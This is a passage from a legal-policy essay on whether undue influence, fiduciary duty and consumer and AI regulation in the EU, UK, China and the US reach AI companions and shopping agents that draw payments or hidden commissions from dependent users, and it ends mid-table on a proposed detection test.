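The answer depends partly on whether undue influence requires wrongdoing, and the authorities disagree. Radcliffe Chambers' *Undue Influence and Duress* (2019) quotes a passage from *Allcard v Skinner* under which the court interferes "on the ground of public policy", to prevent abuse of the relationship between the parties, rather than because the recipient has committed a wrongful act. The judge in *Morley* likewise said that the presumption applies even if the giver made the gift freely. The Court of Appeal in Dennis Pritler's case would have set his gift aside even if Osborn had behaved perfectly.

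On the other side, Lord Nicholls wrote in *Etridge* that the law will not let a transaction stand if someone produced the intention behind it by "an unacceptable means". Lord Justice Lindley said the cases with direct proof involved unfair and improper conduct, such as coercion, overreaching or cheating. Ridge defines the presumption of undue influence as a presumption that someone exerted influence unconscionably. On this view, a claimant does not have to prove wrongdoing because the court presumes it.

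Legal scholars have argued for decades about why courts give relief for undue influence. Peter Birks and Chin Nyuk Yin thought it was because the giver's consent was impaired, while Rick Bigwood thought it was because the other party exploited the giver. Both theories explain the usual case, in which a trusted person takes advantage of someone who is too dependent to refuse, but they give different answers about the animal charity.

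If impaired consent is enough, the retired man's gift should fail, since he was no more independent than he would have been with a human companion. This theory is attractive for AI but needs a limit, because nobody thinks a recipient must return savings that a man gave away after reading a novel or seeing a film. One possible limit is to require that the influence come from a relationship in which the other side responds to the giver individually, which would cover an AI companion but not a novel.

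If courts require exploitation, the charity keeps the money because nobody is to blame. An exploitation theorist could still side with the man in the original example by faulting the company, either for how it designed the companion or for keeping a large gift after learning how the gift came about.

As Marks explains, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin regard AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and propose applying objective standards to them instead of tests that depend on mental state. A judge using this approach could ask, for example, whether a human adviser with the same access to the retired man could properly have made the companion's suggestion without first sending him to someone independent.

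Objective standards fit undue influence fairly well, because judges have never had to find that a recipient like Osborn intended harm. They help less with the animal charity. Even if the companion's behaviour fell short, the operator would be responsible, and a court would still need a reason to make the charity return the gift. If it did order the return, it could at least limit the hardship by excluding whatever the charity had already spent on its work, as the judges in *Allcard* would have done.

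### Widening the doctrine

Some scholars would change the doctrine more radically, by applying it to manipulation between parties who have no close relationship. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz make the best-known proposal of this kind in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). They ran two large experiments on dark patterns, and Hila Keren summarises the results in a review for Jotwell. Manipulative designs were "strikingly effective" at getting people to do things they would not do with a neutral design. The subtler designs worked best, because aggressive ones tended to provoke a backlash. Less educated Americans were more likely to give in.

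Luguri and Strahilevitz conclude that undue influence is the most promising existing doctrine for dealing with dark patterns, because it concerns unfair persuasion that impairs a person's judgement. They recognise that it normally requires a special relationship, and accept that they are proposing to extend the doctrine. Some American courts interpret the relationship requirement broadly, but Keren points out that such cases are few.

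Keren welcomes the extension in *The Unbearable Narrowness of Undue Influence* (2023), arguing that courts have reserved relief for extremely vulnerable people exploited by someone close to them, and that they should apply the doctrine to all forms of contractual manipulation, old and new. She reasons that courts have treated ordinary customers as able to look after themselves, but that everyone is vulnerable to some degree and companies now have the technology to find and exploit those moderate weaknesses systematically.

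Keren is right about ordinary customers. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people did not need to be old or lonely for a chatbot to steer them, and most of them never noticed. But the relationship requirement is useful because it explains why a salesman may push a product in ways that a trusted adviser may not. If courts gave it up, they would need another way to separate manipulation from effective advertising, and the phrase "unfair persuasion" gives them little help.

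The remedy is also a poor fit for large-scale manipulation. A lawsuit is worthwhile to set aside a gift of £60,000 but not to undo one cookie setting. Rules that a regulator enforces against the company would work better for millions of small contracts.

Applying undue influence to an AI companion would stretch the doctrine less than applying it to a cookie banner. A user who has confided in a companion for a year has a relationship much closer to those in the old cases, even if judges have yet to accept it as one. A shopping chatbot that someone has used for five minutes is much more like the dark patterns that Luguri and Strahilevitz studied. The e-book buyers would need Keren's wider doctrine, but the retired man might not.

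Faraoni (2024), in *A Contract Law Perspective on Manipulative Persuasive Technology*, thinks contract law needs something new to address what he calls computational manipulation, in which an AI system uses data about people to influence their decisions without their noticing. His thesis covers English and Italian law. He argues that existing doctrines overlook such manipulation when it involves no deception, because courts generally treat a person's motive for making a contract as irrelevant.

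For example, a system might learn that a man tends to buy life insurance when something reminds him of his father's death, and then arrange the reminder. He understands the policy and the price, and nobody has lied to him, but the system has tampered with his reason for buying. Faraoni would make the motive part of consent when an AI is involved in the manipulation, and would put the resulting contract in a new category, "para-void", between a void contract, which never has any effect, and a voidable one.

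Faraoni adds in a later article, *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques* (2026), that banning manipulation would not remove the problem. The European Union has banned some forms of manipulation, but the ban does not apply in the United Kingdom. Even under a ban, people will be manipulated into signing contracts, and courts will have to decide whether those contracts are valid.

Faraoni's criticism is strongest where the parties have no relationship, because where they do, English judges already ask what produced the giver's intention, which is close to asking about motive. His proposal would also be hard to use in court. Honest sellers give people reasons to buy too, so a judge would need to know which reasons were planted improperly. The buyer would also have to prove an influence that by definition went unnoticed. The retired man's problem is different, because he saw the companion's request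 and can point to it.

### Would a fiduciary duty work better?

Other scholars would put less weight on the user's consent and more on what the operator owes the user. More than a decade ago, Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed treating digital platforms as "information fiduciaries", with duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality towards their users. In a 2019 reply, Lina Khan and David Pozen doubted that anyone could be loyal to both shareholders and users. They argued that a platform's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, and that a company that depends on targeted advertising profits from behaviour that harms its users.

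The proposal never became law. Marks thinks it failed because platforms lacked what fiduciary relationships require: a defined purpose, a real delegation of decisions by the user, and vulnerability that comes from trust. Search engines and social networks, for example, do not offer to manage their users' pensions. In his view, many AI systems do have these features. Courts could recognise the duty without new legislation by looking at how a company designs and markets the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users rely on it.

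He does not claim that every chatbot is a fiduciary. Chatbots range from systems that companies deliberately sell in roles traditionally held by fiduciaries to systems that users credit with an authority they were never presented as having. A company that offers a "doctor bot" would not take on all the duties of a doctor, only those within the scope of what the system undertook to do. But it could not escape those duties through standard terms of service.

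Lange reaches a similar conclusion from business ethics. A fiduciary duty arises when someone undertakes to act in another person's interest and that person reasonably relies on them to do so. A developer undertakes this by designing an assistant that expresses concern for users and invites them to rely on it. The undertaking is stronger if the system has a more sensitive purpose, encourages more disclosure, or is meant to be used for longer. Lange thinks the duty can arise for a general-purpose assistant after months of ordinary use. The developer then owes users loyalty, care, good faith and candour, and can breach these duties even if no user is harmed. On this account, a company may have a conflict of loyalty as soon as it trains its assistant partly to keep users engaged.

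The obvious objection is that an AI agent is a tool, and nobody expects loyalty from a tool. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* replies that the duty would bind the companies that design and deploy these agents, and that the agents, unlike a hammer, offer personalised guidance on every part of life. This answers the objection well, but Khan and Pozen's criticism is harder to answer, because Marks's three missing features do not remove the conflict with shareholders. Law firms and doctors also have to earn money, but mostly from the people they advise. An AI operator funded by advertisers is in a harder position, because a serious duty of loyalty might force it to change how it makes money.

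*Who Does Your AI Work For?* would at least require an agent to disclose conflicts of interest, for example when a platform funded by payday lenders gives advice about loans. The experiments by Cain and colleagues suggest that disclosure can fail or backfire. Marks's duty of loyalty is stricter and would bar self-dealing, kickbacks and the exploitation of emotional reliance.

The table compares the two approaches on five situations. It assumes that a court has accepted that both can apply to AI operators.

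| Situation | Breach of fiduciary duty? | Undue influence? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent recommends a decent £20 product because of a hidden commission | Probably, because the operator has put its own interest first | Probably not, because an ordinary purchase does not call for explanation |
| The operator designs a companion to keep lonely users talking, and they pay nothing | Possibly | No, because there is no transaction to undo |
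| The operator sells what users have confided | Yes, if they did not authorise it | No |
| A dependent user learns of the operator's interest, agrees, and gives it most of their savings | Perhaps not, if the agreement counts as consent | Yes, unless the operator shows that the user decided independently |
| A dependent user gives their savings to an unconnected charity at the companion's suggestion | Perhaps for careless advice, but the operator has gained nothing | Perhaps, if software can exert undue influence |

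A fiduciary duty therefore applies much earlier and to much smaller sums. It covers how an operator designs its product and what it does with private information, even if no user has handed over their savings. This makes it the better tool against hidden commissions, which seldom cost any one user very much.

Undue influence is a stronger test than fiduciary law where the user has agreed to everything. Fiduciary law normally allows self-dealing if the beneficiary consents, so an operator could try to obtain that consent through the same agent the user depends on. A judge applying undue influence would ask whether the user consented freely. The doctrine also does not require an undertaking or a defined role. Osborn had never promised to manage Pritler's affairs in his interest, and a court might well have refused to call her his fiduciary when she first brought him his shopping.

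Neither approach deals easily with an AI companion that someone runs on their own computer. Lange leaves open whether anyone owes a fiduciary duty then, since the original developer may no longer control the system. If the companion persuaded its owner to give £60,000 to a stranger, a claim for undue influence would at least have a defendant, because the stranger has the money. But it would succeed only if the judge accepted that a gift can be tainted by influence that no person or company exerted.

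## What do current laws and company rules already forbid?

English judges have not yet applied undue influence to an AI agent, but legislators and regulators have written rules on manipulative AI and AI companions. Most of these rules forbid deception, protect children, or require operators to remind users that they are talking to software. Few cover an adult who is not deceived, knows the agent is software, and still pays.

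The retired man who gave £60,000 to the company behind his AI companion is a useful test case if we assume that everything the companion wrote was true. The company might close, the gift would help, and he knew who would get it. The message was affectionate, and after a year of nightly conversations he found it very hard to refuse. For comparison, we can also assume that the companion asks him, just as truthfully, to take out a £30 monthly subscription.

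### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025, and two of the bans concern influence. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". A regulator has to show that the technique appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, that the person made a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that this caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

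Article 5(1)(b) applies when a system, whatever technique it uses, exploits a vulnerability that comes from a person's "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation" and distorts their behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Under the Act's preamble, the company need not have intended the harm. This matters for an AI companion because the company may not have planned for it to ask the user for money.

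The European Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. Under the guidelines, financial loss counts as harm, and whether it is significant depends on factors such as how severe it is, how long it lasts and how vulnerable the person is. Losing £60,000 of savings would probably count as significant harm, while paying for a £30 subscription probably would not, though the guidelines also count harm that builds up over time.

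In the retired man's case, the main difficulty in applying the first ban is showing that the company used a prohibited technique. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and leaves people able to decide for themselves. A truthful request from a known source looks like lawful persuasion. A regulator would have to argue that the relationship itself was the technique, because the company built a companion that users become attached to and then asked for money through it. That argument is reasonable, but it would be much harder to prove than a false statement.

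The second ban suits him better because of his age. If he were 45, healthy and lonely, this ban probably would not help. The guidelines say that loneliness, which anyone may experience, is not a specific social or economic situation, though exploiting it may still breach the first ban. Roeingh (2026) notes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the drafters of Article 5(1) did not have relationships with conversational AI in mind. Even a successful case would not undo the gift, because the ban leads to fines and orders against the company.

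### "Undue influence" in European consumer law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 applies to any trader who deals with consumers. BEUC, in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, calls it a "safety net" because the AI Act and other digital laws have a limited scope.

The directive defines "undue influence" more narrowly than English equity does. It means "exploiting a position of power in relation to the consumer" to apply pressure, in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Orange Polska* (2019) that the pressure must actively force the consumer's will. Dennis Pritler's gift would not count as undue influence under that test, because Susan Osborn never pressed him for it. Britain kept a similar definition in its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024,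 so English law now has two different tests for undue influence.

When authorities decide whether a practice is aggressive, they also consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. The retired man may have written about his wife's death many times, but it is unclear whether a company "knows" something that appears only in its conversation logs. An operator would argue that it does not.

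The directive also lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, including telling a consumer that if they do not buy the product, "the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy". This rule fits the companion well, though it seems to have been written for door-to-door salesmen. It forbids this appeal to sympathy even when the statement is true.

If the companion told the retired man that the company would close unless he subscribed, a regulator could plausibly use this item. It would be less useful if the companion said only that it would miss him. It is also doubtful that the item covers the £60,000 gift, because the directive applies to practices connected with selling or supplying a product, and he got nothing new in return. The rule therefore works better for the small payment than for the large one, while undue influence works better for the large one.

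### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. Its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would keep the existing rules, including those on aggressive practices, and add new ones on matters such as manipulative design and personalisation. The proposal is not yet law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions, and that the rules would apply only 12 months after the regulation enters into force.

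Article 10 of the proposal would forbid traders from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and it comes with a list of ten designs that would always be illegal. One of these is repeatedly trying to make people reverse their decisions, according to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. A companion that pleads whenever its user tries to cancel might break this rule, but only if the law treats what the companion writes as part of the interface. A single warm request would not break it, because the rule covers only repeated attempts.

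The proposal would also cover some conduct that never leads to a payment. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". The manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues studied could therefore be an unfair practice, even though the users only stayed a little longer.

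Article 17 recognises that certain AI interactions, like autoplay and endless scrolling, can encourage compulsive use. But Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, complains that the article mostly requires companies to provide an off switch. The Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models. An off switch is weak protection for people who have become attached to a companion, because they are the least likely to use it.

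The new definition of a vulnerable consumer could help the retired man. It covers disability, age, credulity, and any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances, and not just belonging to a category, can make someone vulnerable. Bereavement might well be grave enough. Ordinary loneliness is less certain to qualify, although Domínguez de Olazábal cites it as something that changes how people respond to commercial pressure.

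However, the specific protections for vulnerable adults have gaps. Article 13 would stop traders from using profiling to set harmful personalised prices for people they know, with reasonable certainty, to be vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect more data to find out who is vulnerable. This limit makes sense for a shop, but the operator of an AI companion may already have a year of messages about a user's grief and debts. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, finds it odd that the proposal protects vulnerable adults from such prices but lets games keep selling them loot boxes (paid items with random contents). The same gap could matter for an AI companion that sold random virtual gifts.

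A general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities would have come closest to covering undue influence, but it seems to have been dropped. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that the ban was part of the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment. Article 12 contains only narrower bans, on advertising based on the profiling of minors or on sensitive data such as health. An agent could perhaps still use a conversation about an empty house to choose an advertisement, though not one about depression.

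The EU has so far proposed a rule on emotional dependence itself only for children. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would require AI companions open to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh notes that it would also cover general chatbots, and asks how a company could test for a harm that may take months to appear. A rule for adults would raise the same difficulty.

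### China's rules on human-like AI

China has gone furthest in directly regulating the relationship between users and AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on human-like AI interaction services in December 2025. Final measures followed in April 2026 and took effect on 15 July.

The draft barred operators from using manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps" to induce users to make unreasonable decisions. It also barred them from aiming to replace users' social contacts, control their psychology or make them dependent. An operator that noticed signs of excessive dependence would have to remind the user that they were talking to an AI. Operators would also have to prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use.

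The draft had a separate article on older users. Operators would have to encourage them to name an emergency contact, a little like the trusted contact at an American brokerage firm, and could not offer them imitations of their relatives. The draft included spending controls for children, whose guardians could block purchases, but none for older users.

These details come from the draft, so they show what the regulator wanted to stop but may not bind operators today. The draft's wording would probably cover the request to the retired man, because an "emotional trap" does not require a lie and giving £60,000 to a failing company could well count as an unreasonable decision. The wording is also so broad that an official could use it against a companion that persuaded someone to support an unpopular cause, and the draft gave no test for telling a trap from a friendship that costs money.

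### American companion laws

California and New York both have laws on AI companions, but neither deals with the companion's requests for money.

New York's law, in force since November 2025, defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. At the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours if it continues, the operator must tell users that they are not talking to a human. The operator must also have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

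California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must publish a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. They have extra duties towards users they know to be minors, such as break reminders. The legislature removed the provision most closely related to how companion apps make money, which would have required operators to take steps against rewards at unpredictable intervals and features that encourage more use.

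The retired man gets almost no protection from either law. He already knew he was talking to software, so he would have learned nothing from a reminder every three hours. The reminder could even work like the disclosures in the experiments by Cain and colleagues, if the company later argued that he had received fair warning.

The definitions may be more useful than the duties. New York's lawmakers described a system that remembers, asks about feelings and discusses private matters. That captures fairly well how someone comes to trust an AI companion, so a court deciding whether a confidential relationship existed could borrow the definition.

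### The FTC and the state lawsuits

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices even if no law on AI companions applies. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI's operator and Snap, to explain how they test and run companion chatbots. It also asked how they make money from users' engagement, but focused on children and teenagers. The FTC was using its information-gathering powers to conduct a study, so it did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

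Under the FTC's statute, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The retired man's loss is substantial. The company would say he could have avoided it, since he was free to refuse at any time. The FTC could reply that the company designed a product that made refusal difficult. This resembles the dispute over whether a gift was the giver's free decision, except that here the FTC would have to prove its side.

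State attorneys general have gone further by suing OpenAI. Eight states (Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) each filed a case in their own courts on 14 October 2026. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the cases rest on consumer protection laws and allege harm to adults as well as children. Florida had sued in June.

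According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and then abused that trust. Iowa's attorney general accused the chatbot of pretending to be users' "fake friend". A claimant in an undue influence case would make a similar argument. But the abuse the states describe consists of dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and help with violence, and does not concern users' money.

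OpenAI replied that it had built industry-leading protections for different ages, and pointed to parental controls and break reminders. Most of that reply is about children, so little of it applies to the adults in the complaints. The allegations are unproven, and the courts may reject them.

A win or a favorable settlement for the states would give operators a much stronger reason to change their products than a refund to one user could. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the cases follow an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety.

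The laws also differ in who can use them and what they cost an operator that breaks them.

| Law | Who enforces it | Main penalty or remedy | Would it catch the request for £60,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | National authorities | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Perhaps, if the company exploited his age |
| EU unfair practices directive | National authorities and courts | Fines; consumers can end a contract or claim compensation | Doubtful, because he bought nothing |
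| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | The same, and the Commission in some cross-border cases | Commission fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| China's 2026 measures | The internet regulator and other agencies | Orders to correct or suspend a service | Probably, on the draft's wording |
| California's SB 243 | Injured users | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more | No |
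| New York's companion law | State attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day | No |
| US consumer protection law | FTC and state attorneys general | Court orders, and penalties that vary by state | Perhaps, if the design was unfair |

### What companies tell their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents on how their models should behave, and these cover some conduct that the law does not. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, around five values, including honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend. A model that follows these values should not wear down a dependent user to get money, but the values are too general to determine when encouragement becomes pressure.

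Editions of the Model Spec from 2025 barred the model from adopting goals of its own, such as "revenue or upsell for OpenAI". They also told it to support users' ties to other people and to avoid encouraging emotional reliance, including when someone treats it as a companion.

The rule on revenue stopped the model from deciding on its own to sell things, but a business that built a product on the model could still instruct it to sell. This matters because the chatbot in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues became highly persuasive only when the researchers told it to persuade.

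Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lets businesses that build on Claude restrict what the model does and give it a persona, but says they "cannot actively turn Claude against user interests". Businesses may not order Claude to manipulate users, for example by creating false urgency or exploiting their emotions. Anthropic also says its own interests should get no special weight when Claude advises someone.

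Under the constitution, whether reliance is acceptable depends on whether the person would endorse it on reflection. A user who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, whereas someone who relies on Claude for emotional support may also need other people. Of these rules, this one is closest to the test English judges apply to gifts, because it covers how the person came to depend on the model and not only whether the model told the truth.

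The constitution also warns that something has probably gone wrong if Claude influences a person in a way it "wouldn't be comfortable disclosing". This is a good test for hidden commissions and covert product placement, but it would be less help to the retired man, because the companion asked for the £60,000 openly. The request would have to fail on other grounds, either because it exploited his feelings or because, on reflection, he would not endorse his reliance on the companion.

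AI companies' advertising policies mostly keep advertisements separate from advice. OpenAI said in January 2026 that advertisements would carry labels, would not influence ChatGPT's answers and would not appear near sensitive subjects such as mental health. It also said that it would not sell users' data to advertisers and did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Anthropic said the following month that Claude would stay free of advertisements, partly because people tell it very personal things and should not have to wonder whether it has a commercial motive. Both policies concern payments from third parties, so neither would stop a company from asking its own users for money.

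Users cannot normally enforce these documents. The company that wrote them decides whether its model has complied, and can rewrite them. The documents may still have some legal effect. If a company falsely tells the public that advertisers do not influence its answers, a regulator can treat the claim as deceptive. A judge could also use the documents as evidence of what the company thought its model should not do to people, which might encourage companies to promise less.

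### Who has to prove what?

Most of these laws require proof that the operator did something wrong. The AI Act requires proof of manipulation or exploitation, the unfair practices directive often requires proof of pressure or deception, and SB 243 requires proof that the operator broke its rules on notices and procedures. None of them presumes misconduct from a user's trust in the AI or dependence on it. Under *Etridge*, by contrast, a court could presume undue influence in the retired man's case, and the company would have to rebut that presumption.

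European consumer law already shifts a little of the burden of proof to traders by letting authorities require them to produce evidence that their factual claims are accurate. This doesn't help the retired man, because the companion's claims were accurate.

Before the Commission published the Digital Fairness Act, BEUC (2026) asked that businesses have to prove they had complied with the law once consumers signalled possible misconduct. DSA Observatory (2026) argued in a policy brief that companies can hide unfair practices in the architecture of a digital service, where consumers are unlikely to find them. The Commission itself consulted on reversing the burden of proof where consumers or authorities have disproportionate difficulty getting the evidence, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*.

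DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for technology companies, warned that a reversed burden of proof would lead to "defensive over-compliance". The worry is fair for a rule that covers every button on every website, because a small company could spend more on proving that a design complies than it earns from the design.

Even the reform that consumer groups wanted would have shifted the burden of proof for a different reason than undue influence does. It would have done so because the company has the information, whether the user had visited a hotel-booking site once or confided in an AI companion for a year. Undue influence shifts the burden because one side trusted the other and then made a transfer that the relationship does not readily explain. A rule with those two conditions would exclude most websites and nearly all subscriptions, so DIGITALEUROPE's objection to it would be much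 weaker. The rule would cover the retired man's £60,000, for which a truthful operator currently has very little to prove.

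## How would the test work on an AI agent's chats and payments?

If operators had to explain large payments from users who trust their agents, someone would first have to find those payments. No court, regulator or bank seems to have a procedure for this. The following four-step test is a construction from the law of undue influence and from bank practice, not an existing standard:

1. Does the user trust or depend on the agent?
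2. Do the user's payments call for explanation?
3. Can the operator explain them?
4. If it can't, what should follow: a pause, a refund or a review by a person?

The questions about trust, payments and explanation follow *Etridge*, with the operator treated as the recipient. The idea of a pause comes from banks. If the user doesn't depend on the agent, or the payments are ordinary, the inquiry ends, though the operator may still have broken another rule.

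### What counts as evidence

Operators hold most of the evidence in their chat logs, payment records and system instructions. System instructions are the text operators use to tell a model how to behave, and they are normally hidden from users.

| Question | Chat logs | Payment records | System instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user trust or depend on the agent? | The user keeps asking the agent to decide, or says that nobody else listens | Purchases follow quarrels, goodbyes or confidences | The agent plays a partner, carer or adviser and remembers private details |
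| Do the payments call for explanation? | The agent raised the purchase, or the user pays out of guilt | The total is high for the user's income and earlier habits | The agent promotes purchases when the user is upset |
| Can the operator explain them? | The user gave reasons of their own, knew the total and had independent advice | Spending stayed within a budget that the user chose | The agent had no sales target |

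Signs of trust are so common that a test based on them alone would flag most conversations. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversations that 110 adults donated from Replika and Character.AI. They looked for 14 behaviours that may indicate unhealthy reliance, such as letting the AI judge whether one's feelings are justified. At least one appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but the researchers found harm linked to the AI in only 10.5%, and none of that harm was financial.

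The most common behaviour was treating the AI as a genuine companion, which is hardly evidence of exploitation. Five conversations contained 60.7% of all the messages that showed any of the signs. A sensible test would therefore require a repeated pattern, preferably one that combines affection with deference or isolation. Some signs become more worrying when there is something to buy. One woman told her AI companion that she felt guilty about not making more time for it. If the app sold presents, her guilt would give her a reason to buy one instead of just chatting more.

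The test should compare the payments with what the user can afford and what they used to spend. California's statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, similarly has courts consider any departure from the victim's earlier "course of conduct or dealing". The baseline should be the user's spending before they started using the agent. If it moved forward every month, as it does in much bank monitoring, six months of gifts would make the seventh month's gifts look normal.

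System instructions are the most direct evidence of what the operator wanted. Salvi and colleagues note that a shopping chatbot is difficult to audit without access to its objectives, constraints and logs.

### Twenty-five gifts a month

Suppose a widow lives on $2,400 a month and talks to an AI companion every evening. Each month she sends it 25 virtual gifts at $12 each. One gift costs 0.5% of her monthly income, but all 25 cost $300, or 12.5%. After 14 months she has spent $4,200 on 350 gifts. Even that total is below the $5,000 threshold at which American banks generally have to report suspicious transactions.

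A test applied to each payment separately would pass all 350. That would misuse Lord Justice Lindley's exception for small gifts, which depends on ordinary motives explaining them. Affection explains one $12 present more easily than it explains a widow giving an eighth of her income every month. Victorian judges also looked at totals, as in the case against William Loughnan, though the sums there were very different in scale.

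The user's earlier habits may matter more than the percentage of her income she spends on the companion, because plenty of people happily spend an eighth of their income on golf. Suppose she used to spend $40 a month on presents for her grandchildren and now buys them nothing. In the chats, she asks the companion whether she should visit her sister and tells it that nobody else listens to her. These facts would be enough to justify asking the operator for an explanation.

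Now suppose the system instructions tell the companion to mention the gift shop whenever a user sounds lonely. The operator would have a poor explanation, because it arranged to sell to her when she was least able to refuse. Showing the price of each gift would not help much if she never saw the total. The companion should stop selling to her while a person reviews the case, and she should get her money back unless the reviewer finds evidence against undue influence. A check after three months would have limited her loss to $900.

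The same spending could also be innocent. Suppose the companion never mentions gifts and the app shows a running total. The widow has set herself a $300 limit and talked to her daughter, who thinks the gifts are a reasonable pleasure even though she stands to inherit. The operator then has a good explanation, and everyone should leave the widow alone. The payment records are identical in both versions, so they can justify an inquiry but can't show whether the influence was undue.

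### A commission the shopper never sees

A man has used a shopping agent for a few weeks. He asks it for a vacuum cleaner and buys the $180 model it recommends. The manufacturer pays the agent's operator $27 for each sale, and nobody tells him about the payment.

He has never confided in the agent or let it run his affairs, and $180 is an ordinary price for a vacuum cleaner. So there is no undue influence under the test, which seems right. The hidden commission is still objectionable, but disclosure rules and a duty of loyalty are better ways to address it.

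This man bought only one vacuum cleaner, so the useful total is the one across all customers. If 100,000 people bought the same model on the agent's advice, the operator would have earned $2.7 million in hidden commissions. A regulator or auditor could see that pattern even though an individual shopper can't.

*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) proposes a way to measure such steering in travel agents. A language model playing a traveller considers the same package of hotel and flights twice, once after reading a message from an AI agent that knows about the commission and once after reading a plain list of facts. The measure is how much more often the traveller accepts after the agent's message. With one model as the traveller, the difference was 7.7 percentage points. With another it was 3.5 points, which was not statistically significant, but a larger sample gave a significant difference of about 3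 points.

These figures probably overstate the effect on ordinary customers, because Liu chose packages that the traveller was already close to accepting or refusing. The plain list also contains no sales talk, so some of the difference may come from salesmanship rather than the commission. An auditor could separate the two effects by moving the commission to a rival product and running the same agent again. If the agent then recommended the rival, an innocent explanation would be unlikely. A simpler check would use the short request from *Just Ask for a Table*, which removed the sponsor's advantage in every model tested there. If the agent stopped recommending the vacuum cleaner once the shopper made that request, the auditor would have reason to investigate the commission.

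The commission would matter for undue influence if the man had relied on the agent for every financial decision for a year and then moved his savings into a fund that paid the agent's operator a commission. His reliance would show that he trusted the agent, and the transfer would call for explanation. Hiding the commission would badly weaken the operator's explanation, much as the hidden affair weakened the lender's position in *Hewett v First Plus*.

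### Twenty dollars a month

A woman who earns $3,500 a month pays $20 for an AI companion. She talks to it most evenings, calls it a friend and tells it things she tells nobody else. She is content with the arrangement.

A detector of emotional reliance might well flag her chats. But her subscription costs about 0.6% of her income and she gets the service she pays for, so the payments don't call for explanation. The inquiry ends there, and no one has to decide whether her friendship is healthy.

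After 20 years she will have paid $4,800, more than the widow paid in 14 months. The test has to compare total payments with income over the same period, because a test that only added up payments would eventually flag every loyal customer. Her payments would still be about 0.6% of her income if her pay and the price stayed the same.

If the companion told her that it would forget their conversations unless she moved to a $250 plan, and she agreed that night, the new payment should be assessed separately. Her years of uneventful payments would then count against the operator, because the upgrade would be such a large departure from them.

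### How many alarms would be right?

An operator with a million users can't investigate them all in this detail. It would have to use software to pick out the likely cases, and the results would depend heavily on how rare exploitation is.

Suppose an operator exploits 1,000 of its 1,000,000 users. Its software correctly flags 80% of them, or 800 people, and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000, or 9,990 people. Only about 7% of the flagged users would have been exploited, even though the software looks fairly accurate.

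A second check would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first's. Suppose it also recognises 80% of the exploited users it examines, and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would keep 640 of the 800 correct alarms and about 500 of the 9,990 false ones, so about 56% of the remaining alarms would be right. However, the two checks together would miss 360 exploited users, while the first alone would miss 200.

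The two checks are independent if, among users whom nobody is exploiting, those who set off the first are no more likely than the rest to set off the second. Two programs that read the same chats will rarely be independent, because someone who jokes that they would die without their companion could set off both. In the last row of the table, the second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms.

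| Method | Exploited users flagged | Other users flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
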